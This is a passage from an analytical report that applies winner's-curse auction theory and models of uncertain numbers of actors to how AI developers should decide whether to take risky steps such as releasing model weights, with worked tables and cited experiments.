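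### When dangerous steps are also easy to copy

So far we have assumed that the number of actors is unrelated to the value of the step. Lauermann and Wolinsky (2022), in *A common-value auction with state-dependent participation*, dropped this assumption for auctions. In one of their examples, a borrower knows better than the banks whether the loan is safe and decides how many banks to ask. If risky borrowers ask more banks, each bank should treat being asked as a bad sign. Lauermann and Wolinsky call this a "participation curse", because merely taking part lowers a bidder's estimate of what the good is worth.

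The strength of the curse depends on the ratio of the number of bidders when the good is poor to the number when it is valuable. If a valuable good attracts one bidder from a pool and a poor one attracts a hundred, each member of the pool is a hundred times as likely to be invited when the good is poor. With many bidders, the outcome depends on whether the best possible signal outweighs the bad news of being invited. If it does, an observer can learn something about the good's value from the winning price. Otherwise, the winning bid is almost always the same whether the good is valuable or not, so an observer learns nothing from it.

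A similar link between numbers and value is plausible for some AI capabilities. An attack method that runs on cheap rented hardware does more harm once published than one that needs a national laboratory, and more organisations are likely to have found it already. Suppose two actors are capable if publication is good and ten if it is bad, and the others are naive. A developer that sees green then has two further pieces of evidence, one suggesting that publication is good and the other that it is bad (worked here).

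- Its own capability is a warning. If every organisation in the pool is equally likely to be capable, the developer is five times as likely to be capable if publication is bad.
- The others' restraint is reassuring. A single other actor holds back from a good step 25% of the time, but nine all hold back from a bad one only 7.5% of the time. Restraint therefore favours "good" by 3.3 to 1, because one of nine naive actors would probably have published by mistake.

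Together with the green light, they leave a 67% chance that publication is good. The chance is 91% for a leading developer that would have been capable in either case, because it can ignore the warning. A small laboratory that reached the capability more easily than it expected has to take the warning into account.

The reassurance also depends on the others being naive. If they act on only 22% of green lights, their restraint favours "good" by 1.4 to 1, the warning outweighs it, and the chance for a randomly drawn developer falls to 45%. If good steps are the ones more actors can take, with ten capable of a good step and two of a bad one, restraint by naive actors favours "bad" by nearly 200,000 to 1, because one of nine others would almost certainly have taken a good step already (worked here). A developer that wants to learn from others' restraint therefore needs some idea of whether harmful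 capabilities in its field are easier or harder to develop than beneficial ones.

### Steps that others can take unseen

A developer that reasons from the decisive case does not need to watch the others. But if a developer sees no one act for some time, it may want to treat this as evidence.

Lauermann and Speit designed a "bounce auction" that gives bidders such evidence. The price first falls and then rises, and any bidder can end the auction at any time by buying at the current price. Late in the auction, the longer the good stays unsold, the more reason each bidder has to think it is alone rather than surrounded by pessimists, and the more it is willing to pay. Bidders can draw this inference because everyone would see a sale end the auction.

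Publishing model weights is visible in the same way, because a release is of little use to the public unless people can find it. Training a model or deploying it inside an organisation need not be visible. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 could lead to both visible and hidden actions. If another laboratory published the methods, everybody would soon know. If an intelligence service used them to read intercepted messages, it would have strong reason to hide this, so a lack of reports would not show that it had held back.

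An absence of reports is weaker evidence for "bad" when outsiders are less likely to notice that somebody has acted. With five naive actors, it favours "bad" by 243 to 1 if outsiders are certain to notice, 77 to 1 if they notice nine times in ten, 5.4 to 1 if they notice half the time, and 1.7 to 1 if they notice one time in five (worked here). When outsiders might miss an action, an absence of reports is also weaker evidence that few actors exist, because a large group could have acted unnoticed.

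If other developers may have secretly taken a step, how a developer should decide whether to take it depends on how the harm arises. If the first actor to take the step does all the damage, the developer can reason as if no one else has taken it, because otherwise its own choice changes nothing. But if every laboratory that runs an unsafe system adds a new risk of losing control of it, the developer's choice matters even when others have already acted. It then can't simply assume that they held back, and the lack of reports is only weak evidence that they did.

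### How bidders respond to more rivals

Whether real decision makers draw these inferences matters to a developer because it may fail to draw them itself. It also needs to know how naive the other actors are, since the restraint of naive actors is the strongest evidence. Most research on this question studies auctions in which the item is worth the same to everyone.

Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, compared small and large groups of bidders in the laboratory. They drew an item's value at random from a known range and gave each bidder a private estimate that could be off by up to a fixed, known amount. The highest bidder paid its bid and received the item's value. Participants started with a cash balance and had to stop if they lost it. After each round, they saw the true value and everyone's bids and estimates. All had taken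 part in at least one such experiment before.

The correct adjustment grows with the size of the group. With four bidders, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 60% of the largest possible error, and with seven by 75%. Kagel and Levin (2001) reported the bidders' profits in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*.

| Group size | Average profit per auction | Profit predicted for fully rational bidders |
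|---|---|---|
| 3–4 bidders | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| 6–7 bidders | −$0.54 | $4.82 |

The theory predicted some fall in profit, since rational bidders also earn less in larger groups. But the participants' profits fell much more than that, and individuals bid higher against more rivals, when they should have bid more cautiously to avoid the winner's curse. Kagel and Levin concluded that people had learned how to bid in small groups without learning the principle behind it. AI developers have fewer chances to learn even that much, because they do not get to repeat the same decision about a dangerous release dozens of times and see the true result each time.

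Critics suggested that the participants bid high because they could not lose more than their cash balance. But that incentive would have been stronger in small groups, where a high bid is more likely to win, and the overbidding was worse in large groups. Later experiments that removed the limit on losses still found the winner's curse.

Other experiments found that bidders ignored the number of rivals altogether. Kagel and Levin describe one by Bazerman and Samuelson, who asked business students to bid for jars of coins and paper clips, each jar worth $8. The students' average estimate was $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups ranged from 4 to 26 bidders, but group size had no significant effect on individual bids. In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, adding bidders also left bids unchanged, although in theory they should fall.

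People find the inference hard even with a single rival whose presence is certain. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) re-examines an experiment by Avery and Kagel in which two bidders each see one number between 1 and 4, and the item is worth the sum of the two. A naive bidder adds 2.5, the average value of the unseen number, to their own number. A careful bidder assumes the rival's number just matches their own, and so bids twice their own. According to the estimated formula, experienced participants who saw a 1 bid about 3.33, much closer to the naive 3.5 than to the careful 2. Inexperienced participants were more prone to naive bidding.

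Firms that bid for a living seem to do better, though the evidence is less direct. Hong and Shum (2002), in *Increasing Competition and the Winner's Curse*, studied construction contracts awarded by the State of New Jersey. The lowest bid wins, so the winner tends to be the firm that most underestimated the cost, and a careful firm should bid higher when it has more rivals. Hong and Shum found that the median cost to the state rose with competition in a large subset of the auctions. Their 2001 working paper put the rise at about 15% when the number of bidders went from three to six. An earlier draft, which used data from 1989 to 1997, found the curse particularly strong for highway work, where costs were largely common to all firms. However, these figures come from a model that assumes firms bid rationally, so they show how large the correction should be for such contracts but do not test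 whether firms work it out.

Somaini studied how road-building firms in Michigan responded to rivals' locations. Transport is a large cost, so firms bid more aggressively for projects close to their own plants. Four of the five largest firms bid no lower on projects next to competitors' plants, even though a nearby rival might be expected to force bids down. This fits firms that recognise that winning a contract a well-placed rival did not want may mean they have underestimated its cost. However, experience in construction did not protect professional bidders in the unfamiliar setting of laboratory auctions, where they fell for the winner's curse much as students did.

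Language models make a similar mistake. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, bid against one another for an item worth the same to all of them. The prompts stated the number of rivals and told each copy to maximise its expected profit. When winners paid their own bids, they lost an average of $2.54 with four bidders, $4.40 with five, $5.46 with six and $5.55 with seven. The share of winners that made a profit fell from 24% to zero. These losses show that the model's correction was too small, but they do not prove that it bid higher against more rivals, since bids that ignored the number would also lose more in a larger group. GPT-5-mini, a newer model that reasons at length before answering, bid almost perfectly when each bidder knew what the item was worth to it, but still made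 substantial errors when the value was common and uncertain.

These results suggest that a developer should expect many other actors to be closer to naive than to fully corrected, at least when they first encounter a problem. If so, restraint by actors known to exist is a strong warning, and using an average for the number of actors who may or may not exist is a serious mistake.

None of this shows how people reason when the number of rivals is hidden. Kagel and Levin's participants bid in groups of fixed size, and Shah and colleagues told the models how many rivals they had. The nearest real case is the US government's sale of offshore oil leases, where companies did not know how many others would bid for a tract. According to Kagel and Levin, Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that winners lost money on average on tracts that drew seven or more bids. These losses fit two explanations.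 The companies may have neglected the winner's curse, or they may have corrected for the number of rivals they expected and bid too much whenever more turned up. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau preferred the second explanation, since most tracts drew fewer than six bids. Even a company that corrected perfectly for that many rivals would overpay on crowded tracts.

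## Choosing a threshold when the number of actors is uncertain

A developer that corrects for its best guess at N, the number of capable developers, will correct too little if there are more than it guessed. It can instead assign a probability to each possible N and choose the acting rate that works best on average. In the two-signal model, which simplifies the calculation, each actor sees a signal that is right 75% of the time and, if the signal is green, acts with probability a.

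### Averaging over the possible numbers

For a known N, all the actors hold back from a bad step with probability (1 − a/4)^N and from a good one with probability (1 − 3a/4)^N. Both kinds of step are equally common and both mistakes cost the same, so the group's error rate is

½ × [1 − (1 − a/4)^N + (1 − 3a/4)^N].

Now write π(N) for the probability that there are N capable actors, as judged by an outsider who does not know which organisations they are. The error rate is lowest on average when a maximises

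Σ π(N) × [(1 − a/4)^N − (1 − 3a/4)^N],

where the sum runs over every possible N. Differentiating with respect to a and setting the result to zero gives

3 × Σ π(N) × N × (1 − 3a/4)^(N−1) = Σ π(N) × N × (1 − a/4)^(N−1).

If everyone acts slightly more often, the group takes more good actions and more bad ones. The left side measures the gain and the right side measures the loss, and the two are equal at the best rate.

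Each N is weighted by its probability and by two other terms. The factor N gives large groups more weight, because a change in the shared rate alters the behaviour of more actors. The term raised to the power N − 1, which is the chance that all the others hold back, gives large groups less weight, because one actor's choice rarely decides the outcome in a large group.

Harstad and colleagues found the same two weights in auctions. They proved that if bidders with better signals always bid more, the equilibrium bid is a weighted average of the bids that would be right if the number of bidders were known. Each number's weight is its probability multiplied by the number itself and by the chance that the bidder is on the margin between winning and losing. Acting rates, however, cannot be averaged in this way.

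### Two actors or eighteen

Suppose there are either two capable actors or eighteen, with equal odds. The average is ten, and the best rate for a known group of ten is 0.22. To find the true optimum, put the two numbers into the expression above. For N = 2 the difference in brackets simplifies to a − a²/2, so the developers should maximise

½ × [a − a²/2 + (1 − a/4)^18 − (1 − 3a/4)^18].

Setting the derivative to zero gives

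1 − a − 4.5 × (1 − a/4)^17 + 13.5 × (1 − 3a/4)^17 = 0.

This equation has three solutions between zero and one: a peak in the expression at about 0.17, a trough at about 0.47 and a second peak at about 0.96. The table compares them with other rates. All figures were calculated for this report. A group that always acted or never acted would be wrong half the time.

| Acting rate | Errors with 2 actors | Errors with 18 actors | Average |
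|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (best for 18) | 44.3% | 30.3% | 37.3% |
| 0.17 (first peak) | 42.2% | 31.4% | 36.8% |
| 0.22 (best for 10) | 40.3% | 33.7% | 37.0% |
| 0.47 (trough) | 32.0% | 44.8% | 38.4% |
| 0.96 (second peak) | 25.0% | 49.6% | 37.3% |
| 1.00 (naive, and best for 2) | 25.0% | 49.7% | 37.4% |

The first peak is the best choice, but it is only half a percentage point better than the second, which requires almost no restraint. A threshold halfway between them does worse than either.

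There are two peaks because the group size that carries more weight depends on how often everyone acts. If everyone acts very rarely, an actor is nearly always decisive whatever the size of the group, so the factor N largely determines the weights. The group of eighteen then counts nine times as much as the pair, which favours restraint. If everyone acts on 96% of green lights, a group of eighteen will almost certainly take a bad step whatever any one member does. An actor facing a bad step is then decisive mainly when there are only two actors, so the pair counts nine times as much as the group of eighteen and acting is favoured.

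Both peaks are also equilibria, meaning that no developer can improve the outcome by changing its own rule alone. Emmons and colleagues' result covers any shared rule that small changes cannot improve, even if a very different rule would be better. A group of developers used to acting freely could therefore stay at the worse peak.

A small change in belief can reverse which peak is better. If the probability of "only two" rises from 50% to 55%, the first peak moves to 0.19 and gives an error rate of 37.3%, while the second gives 36.1%. As the probability passes about 51.5%, the share of green lights a developer should act on jumps from 18% to 96% (calculated for this report).

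Milder uncertainty does not have this effect. Each row below gives equal odds to the listed numbers, which always average ten (worked here).

| Number of capable actors | Best acting rate |
|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | 0.22 |
| 6 or 14 | 0.22 |
| 4 or 16 | 0.22 |
| 2 or 18 | 0.17 |
| 1 or 19 | 1.00 |

A developer sure that at least four actors are capable loses almost nothing by using the average here. The loss becomes a problem when the developer thinks there might be only one or two capable actors, because a group that small needs no correction.

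The flip also depends on how finely actors can grade their evidence. Suppose that, in the model with normally distributed errors, the step is worth either 1 or −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of one. If two and eighteen actors are equally likely, there is a single best threshold, 1.31. Raising the probability of two actors to 55% lowers it smoothly to 1.23. An actor that can require very strong evidence before acting has a sensible intermediate option, which an actor that sees only a red or green signal lacks.

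The flip returns even in that model when the uncertainty is much wider. If there is either one capable actor or a thousand, the best threshold is about 3.3 when the probability of being alone is 59%, and zero when it is 60% (calculated for this report). So when a developer is very unsure how many others there are, a shift of one or two percentage points in its beliefs can change the advice from strong restraint to almost none.

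### Whether being capable is evidence that others are

The probabilities π(N) belong to an outsider. A developer also knows that it is capable itself, which is more likely if many organisations are.

*Auctions with a Stochastic Number of Bidders* (McAfee and McMillan, 1985) models bidders as drawn at random from a larger pool, so a bidder that has been drawn should use that fact to revise its beliefs about the number of rivals. Milchtaich's *Random-Player Games* gives an extreme example, a game that is equally likely to have one player or a million identical ones. An outsider puts the chance of a single player at one half, but a player should put the odds at a million to one that there are others in the game.

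If the actors are interchangeable, a participant should multiply the probability of each N by N and then rescale the results to add up to one. In the example with two or eighteen actors, a capable developer should put the probability of eighteen at 90%. The factor N in the formula for the best rate applies the same weighting. A developer that updates on its own capability and then reasons from the decisive case therefore reaches the same balance as a planner choosing one rate for everybody.

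Being a capable developer is always evidence for a larger total number of actors over a smaller one, but it does not always mean expecting more rivals than the total an outsider expects. The expected number of others is the outsider's average total, minus one, plus the variance divided by that average. If there are certainly ten actors, each has nine others. If two and eighteen actors are equally likely, an outsider still expects ten, but a capable developer should expect 15.4 others (worked here).

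The Poisson distribution falls exactly between these cases, because its variance equals its average. Myerson (1998), in *Population uncertainty and Poisson games*, proved that only games with a Poisson number of players have both of these properties: the numbers of players choosing different actions are independent of one another, and a player has the same beliefs about the other players as an outsider has about all of them. Lauermann and Speit used the second property for their bidders, whose beliefs about the number of rivals do not change when they enter the auction. They compared it to events that occur at random at a steady rate, where one event gives no information about how many others will occur.

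A Poisson belief also makes the correction simple. If the average is μ, the expression to maximise becomes

e^(−μa/4) − e^(−3μa/4),

which has a single peak at a = 2 ln 3 / μ, or about 2.2 divided by the average (worked here). If μ is below 2.2, everyone should act on every green light. The best rate changes gradually with the average and never jumps.

A Poisson distribution for the number of capable developers is plausible when many organisations each have a small, independent chance of being capable. But AI developers often become capable for the same reason. If a training method leaks or hardware becomes much cheaper, a dozen organisations may be able to take a step that none could take before. Such shared causes raise the variance of the number above its mean, so a developer that is itself capable should expect more rivals than the outsider would.

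Real capable actors are not interchangeable, although the analysis so far treats them as if they were. Suppose that one established laboratory would be capable in any case, and that either one or all of seventeen possible programmes also exist, with equal odds. The laboratory learns nothing from its own capability, so it keeps even odds between the two scenarios. Any given programme is certain to exist in the large scenario but has only a one in seventeen chance of existing in the small one, so a programme that does exist should give odds of 17 to 1 that there are eighteen actors.

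The laboratory and the programme should therefore draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose each sees a green light, and each of the other actors acts on 17% of green lights. If both assume that the others hold back, the laboratory should put the chance that the step is good at 67% and go ahead, while the programme should put it at 46% and hold back (calculated for this report).

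*Volunteering under Population Uncertainty* (Hillenbrand and Winter, 2017) reports an experiment that put everyone in the laboratory's position. Participants played a volunteer's dilemma, in which each group member gains €10 if at least one of them pays a cost, here €4 or €5. Some knew that their group had three members, while others knew only that it had one, three or five, with equal odds. For each session with an uncertain group size, the researchers invited fifteen people and divided all of them into groups of one randomly chosen size. Everyone played regardless of the size chosen, so being in the game gave participants no reason to revise the odds.

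At the lower cost, the predicted rate of volunteering was 36% in a group of three and 58% under this uncertainty. A participant who might be alone has a strong reason to act, and Hillenbrand and Winter found that uncertainty did increase volunteering. If they had instead drawn one, three or five players from a large pool and sent the rest home, being chosen would have been evidence of a larger group. The predicted rate would then have fallen to 31%, lower than with a known group of three (calculated for this report). The same range of possible group sizes can therefore make people more or less willing to act, depending on whether taking part is evidence about the group's size.

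A developer should therefore ask how it became capable. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, Joseph Rotblat was right to expect that other physicists would learn what he had, because they could run the same experiments. A company that depended on years of privately collected data has less reason to think that others have caught up. However, companies may be too quick to believe that their success was inevitable, and one that wrongly believes this will correct too little.

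Philosophers disagree about the answer when the scenario determines whether the observer exists. Suppose a coin toss decides whether one person or two identical people are created, each in a separate room. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person who wakes there should still think both results equally likely. Under the self-indication assumption, they should think it twice as likely that there are two people, because there are then two people they could be. A secret programme founded only because many others were founded is in a similar position.

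Armstrong (2011) argued in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that people can often make the right decision without settling this dispute. Someone who leaves the probabilities alone but treats their choice as deciding what all their copies do generally acts the same way as someone who gives more weight to larger numbers of copies and considers only the effect of their own choice. For developers with a shared aim, either method includes the factor N once.

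A developer can set the wrong threshold by leaving N out or by counting it twice. If there are either two or eighteen interchangeable actors, a developer that ignores both the evidence from its own capability and the number of others following the same rule would act on over 99% of green lights, while one that counts N for both reasons would act on 13%. The correct figure is 17% (calculated here).

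### When the probabilities are themselves a guess

Nobody has a reliable π(N) for secret projects, so a developer must decide how far to trust its own. It could use its best guess at π(N). This uses everything the developer knows, including facts that make large numbers unlikely, and gives the lowest expected error if the guess is sound. The flip between peaks also matters less than it appears to from one developer's point of view. At even odds between two and eighteen actors, a group that picks the wrong peak errs only half a percentage point more often.

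The main weakness of using a best guess is that developers will not all make the same one. The formula assumes they share a rate, but developers on either side of the switching point would choose very different rates. Suppose nine of eighteen developers act on 18% of green lights and the other nine act on 96%. The group then takes 94% of bad steps, compared with 56% if all eighteen keep to 18% (calculated for this report). The cautious half gives up many good opportunities, yet the group is hardly safer than it would be with no restraint.

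Planning for the largest plausible N avoids much of this disagreement, since developers need to agree only on an upper limit. It also guarantees that if every actor uses the best rate for eighteen, the group takes a bad step at most 43% of the time, as long as there are no more than eighteen actors. Bidders sometimes take a similar precaution. *Not Knowing the Competition*, a study of auctions in which most bidders were small local operators, describes how risk-averse bidders insure themselves against a large number of entrants by bidding relatively high. The study also finds evidence that bidders were unsure of the number of competitors, because a bidder certain of being alone would have offered only the minimum price.

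Planning for the largest N can block most good steps when few actors exist. If developers plan for a hundred and there are only two, they miss 97% of good steps (calculated for this report). The upper limit may also be the figure they know least about, since it depends on the best-hidden projects. And planning for it is not the most cautious policy in every sense. When missing a good step is as bad as taking a bad one, a group that plans for eighteen actors when there are only two errs 44% of the time instead of 30%.

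This policy makes most sense when bad steps do much more harm than good ones do good, as an irreversible release might. If taking a bad step does twice as much harm as missing a good one, and two or eighteen actors are equally likely, the second peak disappears. The best rate is then 0.054, compared with 0.047 for a known group of eighteen (worked here). A developer that plans for the larger number therefore loses very little, and raising the probability of only two actors to 55% no longer reverses the advice. If a bad step does more than three times as much harm as missing a good one, even a lone actor should ignore a green light that is right only three times in four, so the number of actors no longer matters.

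A third approach uses a range of distributions. *Empirical Relevance of Ambiguity in First Price Auction Models* (2015) explains that Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this idea a formal basis in 1989. Under what economists call the maxmin rule, a decision maker starts with a set of distributions that seem equally reasonable, finds the lowest expected result each choice could have under any of them, and picks the choice for which that result is highest. *Optimal auctions with ambiguity* (Bose, Ozdenoren and Pape, 2006) applies the rule to bidders who are unsure how rivals' valuations are distributed, and *Auctions with uncertain numbers of bidders* (Levin and Ozdenoren, 2004) applies it to bidders who are unsure how many rivals they have.

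Using a range of probabilities makes a developer's acting rate less sensitive to small changes in belief. With a single probability, a change of one percentage point that the developer cannot justify can move the rate between 0.18 and 0.96. If the developer thinks only that the probability of two actors is between 45% and 55%, the rule gives a rate of 0.19. If the range is 40% to 60%, the rate is 0.29, and the group errs 37.6% of the time whether there are two actors or eighteen (calculated here).

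However, this steadiness brings little protection here. With the wider range, the first peak's rate of 0.17 gives an error rate of 37.9% at worst, only 0.3 percentage points higher than the maxmin rate. It does 0.8 points better at even odds and 1.9 points better at the favourable end (worked here). The maxmin rule gives up these gains because it considers only the most pessimistic distribution. It also leaves the developer to decide which distributions are reasonable. If the developer includes every conceivable number of hidden projects, a few far-fetched possibilities can determine the answer, but a narrow range brings back the confidence that the method was meant to avoid.

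A range of distributions may be more useful for deciding whether to investigate further. If every distribution in the range leads to about the same rate, a developer can act without a better estimate. If the rates differ widely, the number of actors is worth finding out. Suppose two actors and eighteen are equally likely. Developers that knew which was true could use the right rate in each case and would err 27.6% of the time on average. Without knowing, they would err at least 36.8% of the time (calculated for this report). Levin and Ozdenoren similarly found that, in auctions where winners pay their own bids, bidders using the maxmin rule prefer that the seller reveal how many rivals they face.

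## What happens when developers count too few or too many

A developer that spreads its belief over several values of N allows for being wrong, but many developers will settle on one number, and the available counts differ widely. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes three frontier champions in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. In the two-signal model, a developer that counted only the three would act on 70% of green lights, while one that added three dozen Chinese companies would act on 6% (calculated for this report). Gul was writing about commercial competition, so neither count is N for any particular step, but a developer could easily mistake either for it.

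### When everyone believes the same wrong number

Suppose there are ten capable actors, who all share the same belief, right or wrong, about how many there are. Each uses the acting rate that would be best if that belief were true. Good and bad steps are equally common, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The table shows the results, calculated for this report.

| Number they believe in | Acting rate | Bad steps taken | Good steps missed | Overall error rate |
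|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 85% | 0.1% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.43 | 68% | 2% | 35% |
| 10 (correct) | 0.22 | 43% | 17% | 30% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 24% | 43% | 33% |
| 50 | 0.04 | 10% | 72% | 41% |

Even developers with the correct count often make both mistakes. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) studied juries that must be unanimous to convict. They found that when jurors reason from the case in which their own vote decides the verdict, both kinds of error can be common, and a larger jury may convict more innocent defendants. A jury convicts only if every juror agrees, just as a risky step doesn't happen only if every developer holds back. Convicting an innocent defendant is thus like missing a good step, which also becomes more common as a correctly counted group grows.

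The damage from a wrong count depends on the ratio of the true number to the believed one. In a large group, the best acting rate is about 2 ln 3 divided by B, the number the actors believe in. If N actors use that rate, about (N/B) × ½ ln 3 of them will act on a bad step on average, and three times as many on a good one. Writing r for N/B, the probabilities are approximately

bad step taken: 1 − 3^(−r/2)

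good step missed: 3^(−3r/2).

If developers think there are half as many of them as there really are, r is 2, and as a group they take two thirds of bad steps and miss one good step in 27. By exact calculation, a hundred developers who think there are fifty take 67% of bad steps and miss 4% of good ones, while ten who think there are five take 68% and miss 2%. The overall error rate is 35% in both cases (calculated for this report). Because the error rate depends mainly on the proportion of developers overlooked, missing five is a serious mistake when there are ten but a trivial one when there are a hundred.

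Undercounting does somewhat more harm than overcounting by the same factor. In a large group, a fourfold undercount raises the error rate from 31% to 45%, and a fourfold overcount raises it to 40% (calculated here).

Undercounting may also come more naturally than overcounting. *eBay's Crowded Evenings*, a study of when eBay sellers set their auctions to end, found that a disproportionate share ended during the busiest hours for bidding. Items were less likely to sell at those hours and fetched lower prices, apparently because too many sellers had chosen them. Sellers who had probably picked their ending time strategically were more likely to do this, so inattention alone does not explain it. These sellers neglected competitors they could have seen, and it is even easier for developers to leave out a hidden rival they cannot look up.

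The offshore oil leases that companies bought at a loss on crowded tracts may be a costlier example. In *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987) studied federal lease sales on the Outer Continental Shelf (OCS) from 1954 to 1969. Where companies had information of similar quality, the data were consistent with bidders knowing neither the actual nor the potential number of rivals, though this evidence was less conclusive than the results for sales with one better-informed bidder. A company that expects the usual number of rivals on every tract will undercount them on crowded tracts and overcount them on quiet ones. Only the undercount shows up as a loss in its accounts, because companies don't record the profit they missed on leases they failed to win.

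A developer that miscounts alone does no expected harm as long as the others use the best rate, according to Armstrong's result on weak equilibria. Suppose nine developers correctly believe there are ten actors and the tenth believes there are five. The group then takes 46% of bad steps instead of 43% and misses 14% of good ones instead of 17%, and the two changes cancel (calculated for this report). The harm comes from errors that several developers share, which are likely when they all rely on the same published lists.

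### When developers disagree about the number

If five of the ten developers think there are 5 actors and the other five think there are 20, the first group acts on 43% of green lights and the second on 11%. Together, the ten take 51% of bad steps and miss 9% of good ones (calculated for this report).

Developers with the lowest counts act most readily, so their errors affect the group's results most. The five undercounters alone would take 43% of bad steps, compared with 13% for the five overcounters alone. Because a developer's acting rate is roughly 2.2 divided by the number it believes, the group behaves as if everyone held the harmonic mean of its members' beliefs, which depends mostly on the smallest numbers. Here the harmonic mean is 8, although the ordinary average is 12.5. If half the developers believe there are 3 and half believe there are 50, their average belief is 26.5, well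 above the true number of 10. Yet they take 64% of bad steps, nearly as many as if they all believed there were 5 (calculated for this report).

Extreme members had a similar influence in the experiment where business students bid for jars of coins and paper clips. Individual bids did not rise with group size, but the average winning bid did. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse: Lessons from the Economics Laboratory*, reported that this average was sensitive to a handful of grossly inflated bids.

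Disagreement about the number of developers makes the group more likely to act but barely changes its overall error rate. When half the developers believe there are 5 and half believe there are 20, the error rate is 30.0%, compared with 29.8% when everyone is right, because the two errors offset each other. Correcting only some of the developers can therefore raise the error rate. If the overcounters learn the true number while the others still believe there are 5, it rises to 31.5%. If only the undercounters learn it, the group takes far fewer bad steps (34%) but misses so many more good ones that the error rate still rises to 30.5% (calculated here).

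One developer can make up for the others' overcounting much more easily than for their undercounting, because it can act when they hold back but cannot stop them from acting. If nine developers believe in 20 actors and the tenth acts on every green light, the error rate is 26.6%, compared with 33.4% if all ten believe in 20. If nine believe in 5 and the tenth never acts, the rate is 33.5%, compared with 34.9% if all ten believe in 5 (calculated here).

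Developers may also have reasons to mislead one another about how many of them are capable. Kagel recounts how three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, claimed in 1971 that oil companies had earned poor returns on offshore leases because they ignored the winner's curse. Many economists were sceptical, and cartel theory offered a simpler explanation for the claim, which was that talk of the curse could help companies persuade their rivals to bid less. Similarly, a developer that wants to be first gains if others believe N is large and hold back. Developers should therefore be wary of a rival's estimate of N when the rival would benefit from their restraint.

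### Guessing what the others believe

A developer that knows the true number still has to guess what the others believe, because their beliefs determine how readily they act and so what their restraint means. If the others' acting rate is a′, the odds that the step is good, given a green light and restraint by all N − 1 others, are

3 × [(1 − 3a′/4) / (1 − a′/4)]^(N−1).

The table applies this to a developer that knows there are nine others (worked here).

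| What the nine others believe | Their acting rate (a′) | Their restraint favours "bad" by | Chance that the step is good, given a green light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: they ignore the count | 1.00 | 19,683 to 1 | 0.02% |
| There are 5 actors | 0.43 | 12 to 1 | 20% |
| There are 10 actors | 0.22 | 3 to 1 | 50% |
| There are 20 actors | 0.11 | 1.7 to 1 | 64% |
| There are 50 actors | 0.04 | 1.2 to 1 | 71% |

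Developers who undercount act on much of the favourable evidence they see, so their restraint is a strong warning. Those who overcount would probably have held back anyway, so their restraint is only weak evidence against acting. If the others believe there are 5 actors, a developer should never act on a single green light, but if they believe there are 20, it should always act on one. The moderate rate of 0.22 is one of its best choices only when the others count correctly.

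This makes a mistake about other people's beliefs dangerous even when everyone's own count is correct. Suppose all ten developers know that there are ten, but each thinks the others believe there are 20. Each then acts on every green light, and together they take 94% of bad steps, the same share as if none of them corrected for the curse. If each thinks the others believe there are 5, nobody acts and they miss every good step.

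Economists have studied similar mistakes in social learning, where people draw conclusions from what others do. *Learning about informativeness* (2024) reviews mixed results. Bohren and Hauser found that learning withstands small errors in how people model one another, while Frick, Iijima and Ishii found that even a slight misunderstanding of other people's preferences or types can severely disrupt it. The two-signal model is also sensitive to slight errors. A developer that thinks the others act on 21% of green lights, when they act on 22%, moves from indifference to always acting. If only one developer makes this error, it does no expected harm, but if all ten make it, they all act on every green light.

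There is some evidence that underrating other people's information can be useful. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko, Müller and colleagues, 2023) models people who decide one after another and think their predecessors' information is worse than it is. They rely more on their own evidence, so their actions reveal more of it to those who come later. Mild underrating improves the outcome, but too much of it makes the outcome worse, as does overrating others. The benefit depends on successors who can learn from a mistake and choose differently. If a developer underrates the warning in others' decisions not to publish and releases a dangerous model's weights, later developers may learn from the error but cannot withdraw the weights.

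A hidden actor is in a special position because it knows of one more actor than the visible ones do. Suppose nine visible developers believe that there are nine of them, and a tenth is watching unseen. The nine choose their acting rate so that restraint by eight others exactly cancels a green light, which means that it divides the odds by three. The hidden actor has nine others to consider, so if it sees green, its odds in the decisive case are

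3 × 3^(−9/8) = 3^(−1/8) ≈ 0.87,

or a 47% chance that the step is good. It should hold back.

The same is true for three or more visible developers, provided they have corrected for one another and do not suspect that anyone else exists. They already act as often as the group should, so any action by the hidden actor is surplus. With nine visible developers, the hidden actor's choice makes little difference to the error rate, which is 29.7% if it always holds back and 30.6% if it acts on every green light. With three, the rates are 27.3% and 30.3% (calculated for this report).

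The advice reverses if the visible developers overestimate how many hidden actors there are. If they think there are 20 when there are only ten, a hidden actor should act on a green light, like any other developer whose rivals overcount. A hidden actor therefore needs to know how many actors the visible developers suspect, which it can perhaps learn from their public statements. The visible developers can't learn a hidden actor's beliefs this way.

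### When a bad step costs more than a missed one

So far the two kinds of mistake have cost the same. Now let c be the harm from a bad step divided by the benefit of a good one. A developer should act if the odds in favour of the step are better than c to 1, so the best shared acting rate satisfies

3 × [(1 − 3a/4) / (1 − a/4)]^(N−1) = c.

The acting rate falls to zero as c rises towards 3. When c is 3 or more, the count makes no difference, because a green light gives odds of 3 to 1 and the others' restraint can only lower them.

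Just below that limit, the count matters a great deal, and undercounting becomes a much worse mistake than overcounting. The next table shows how much of the achievable benefit ten developers keep when they choose the best rate for the number of developers they think there are. On this scale, 0% is the result if nobody ever acts and 100% is the result with the correct count (calculated for this report).

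| Harm of a bad step relative to the gain from a good one | All believe in 5 | All believe in 10 | All believe in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 75% | 100% | 83% |
| Twice as large | 23% | 100% | 76% |
| Three times as large or more | Nobody acts | Nobody acts | Nobody acts |

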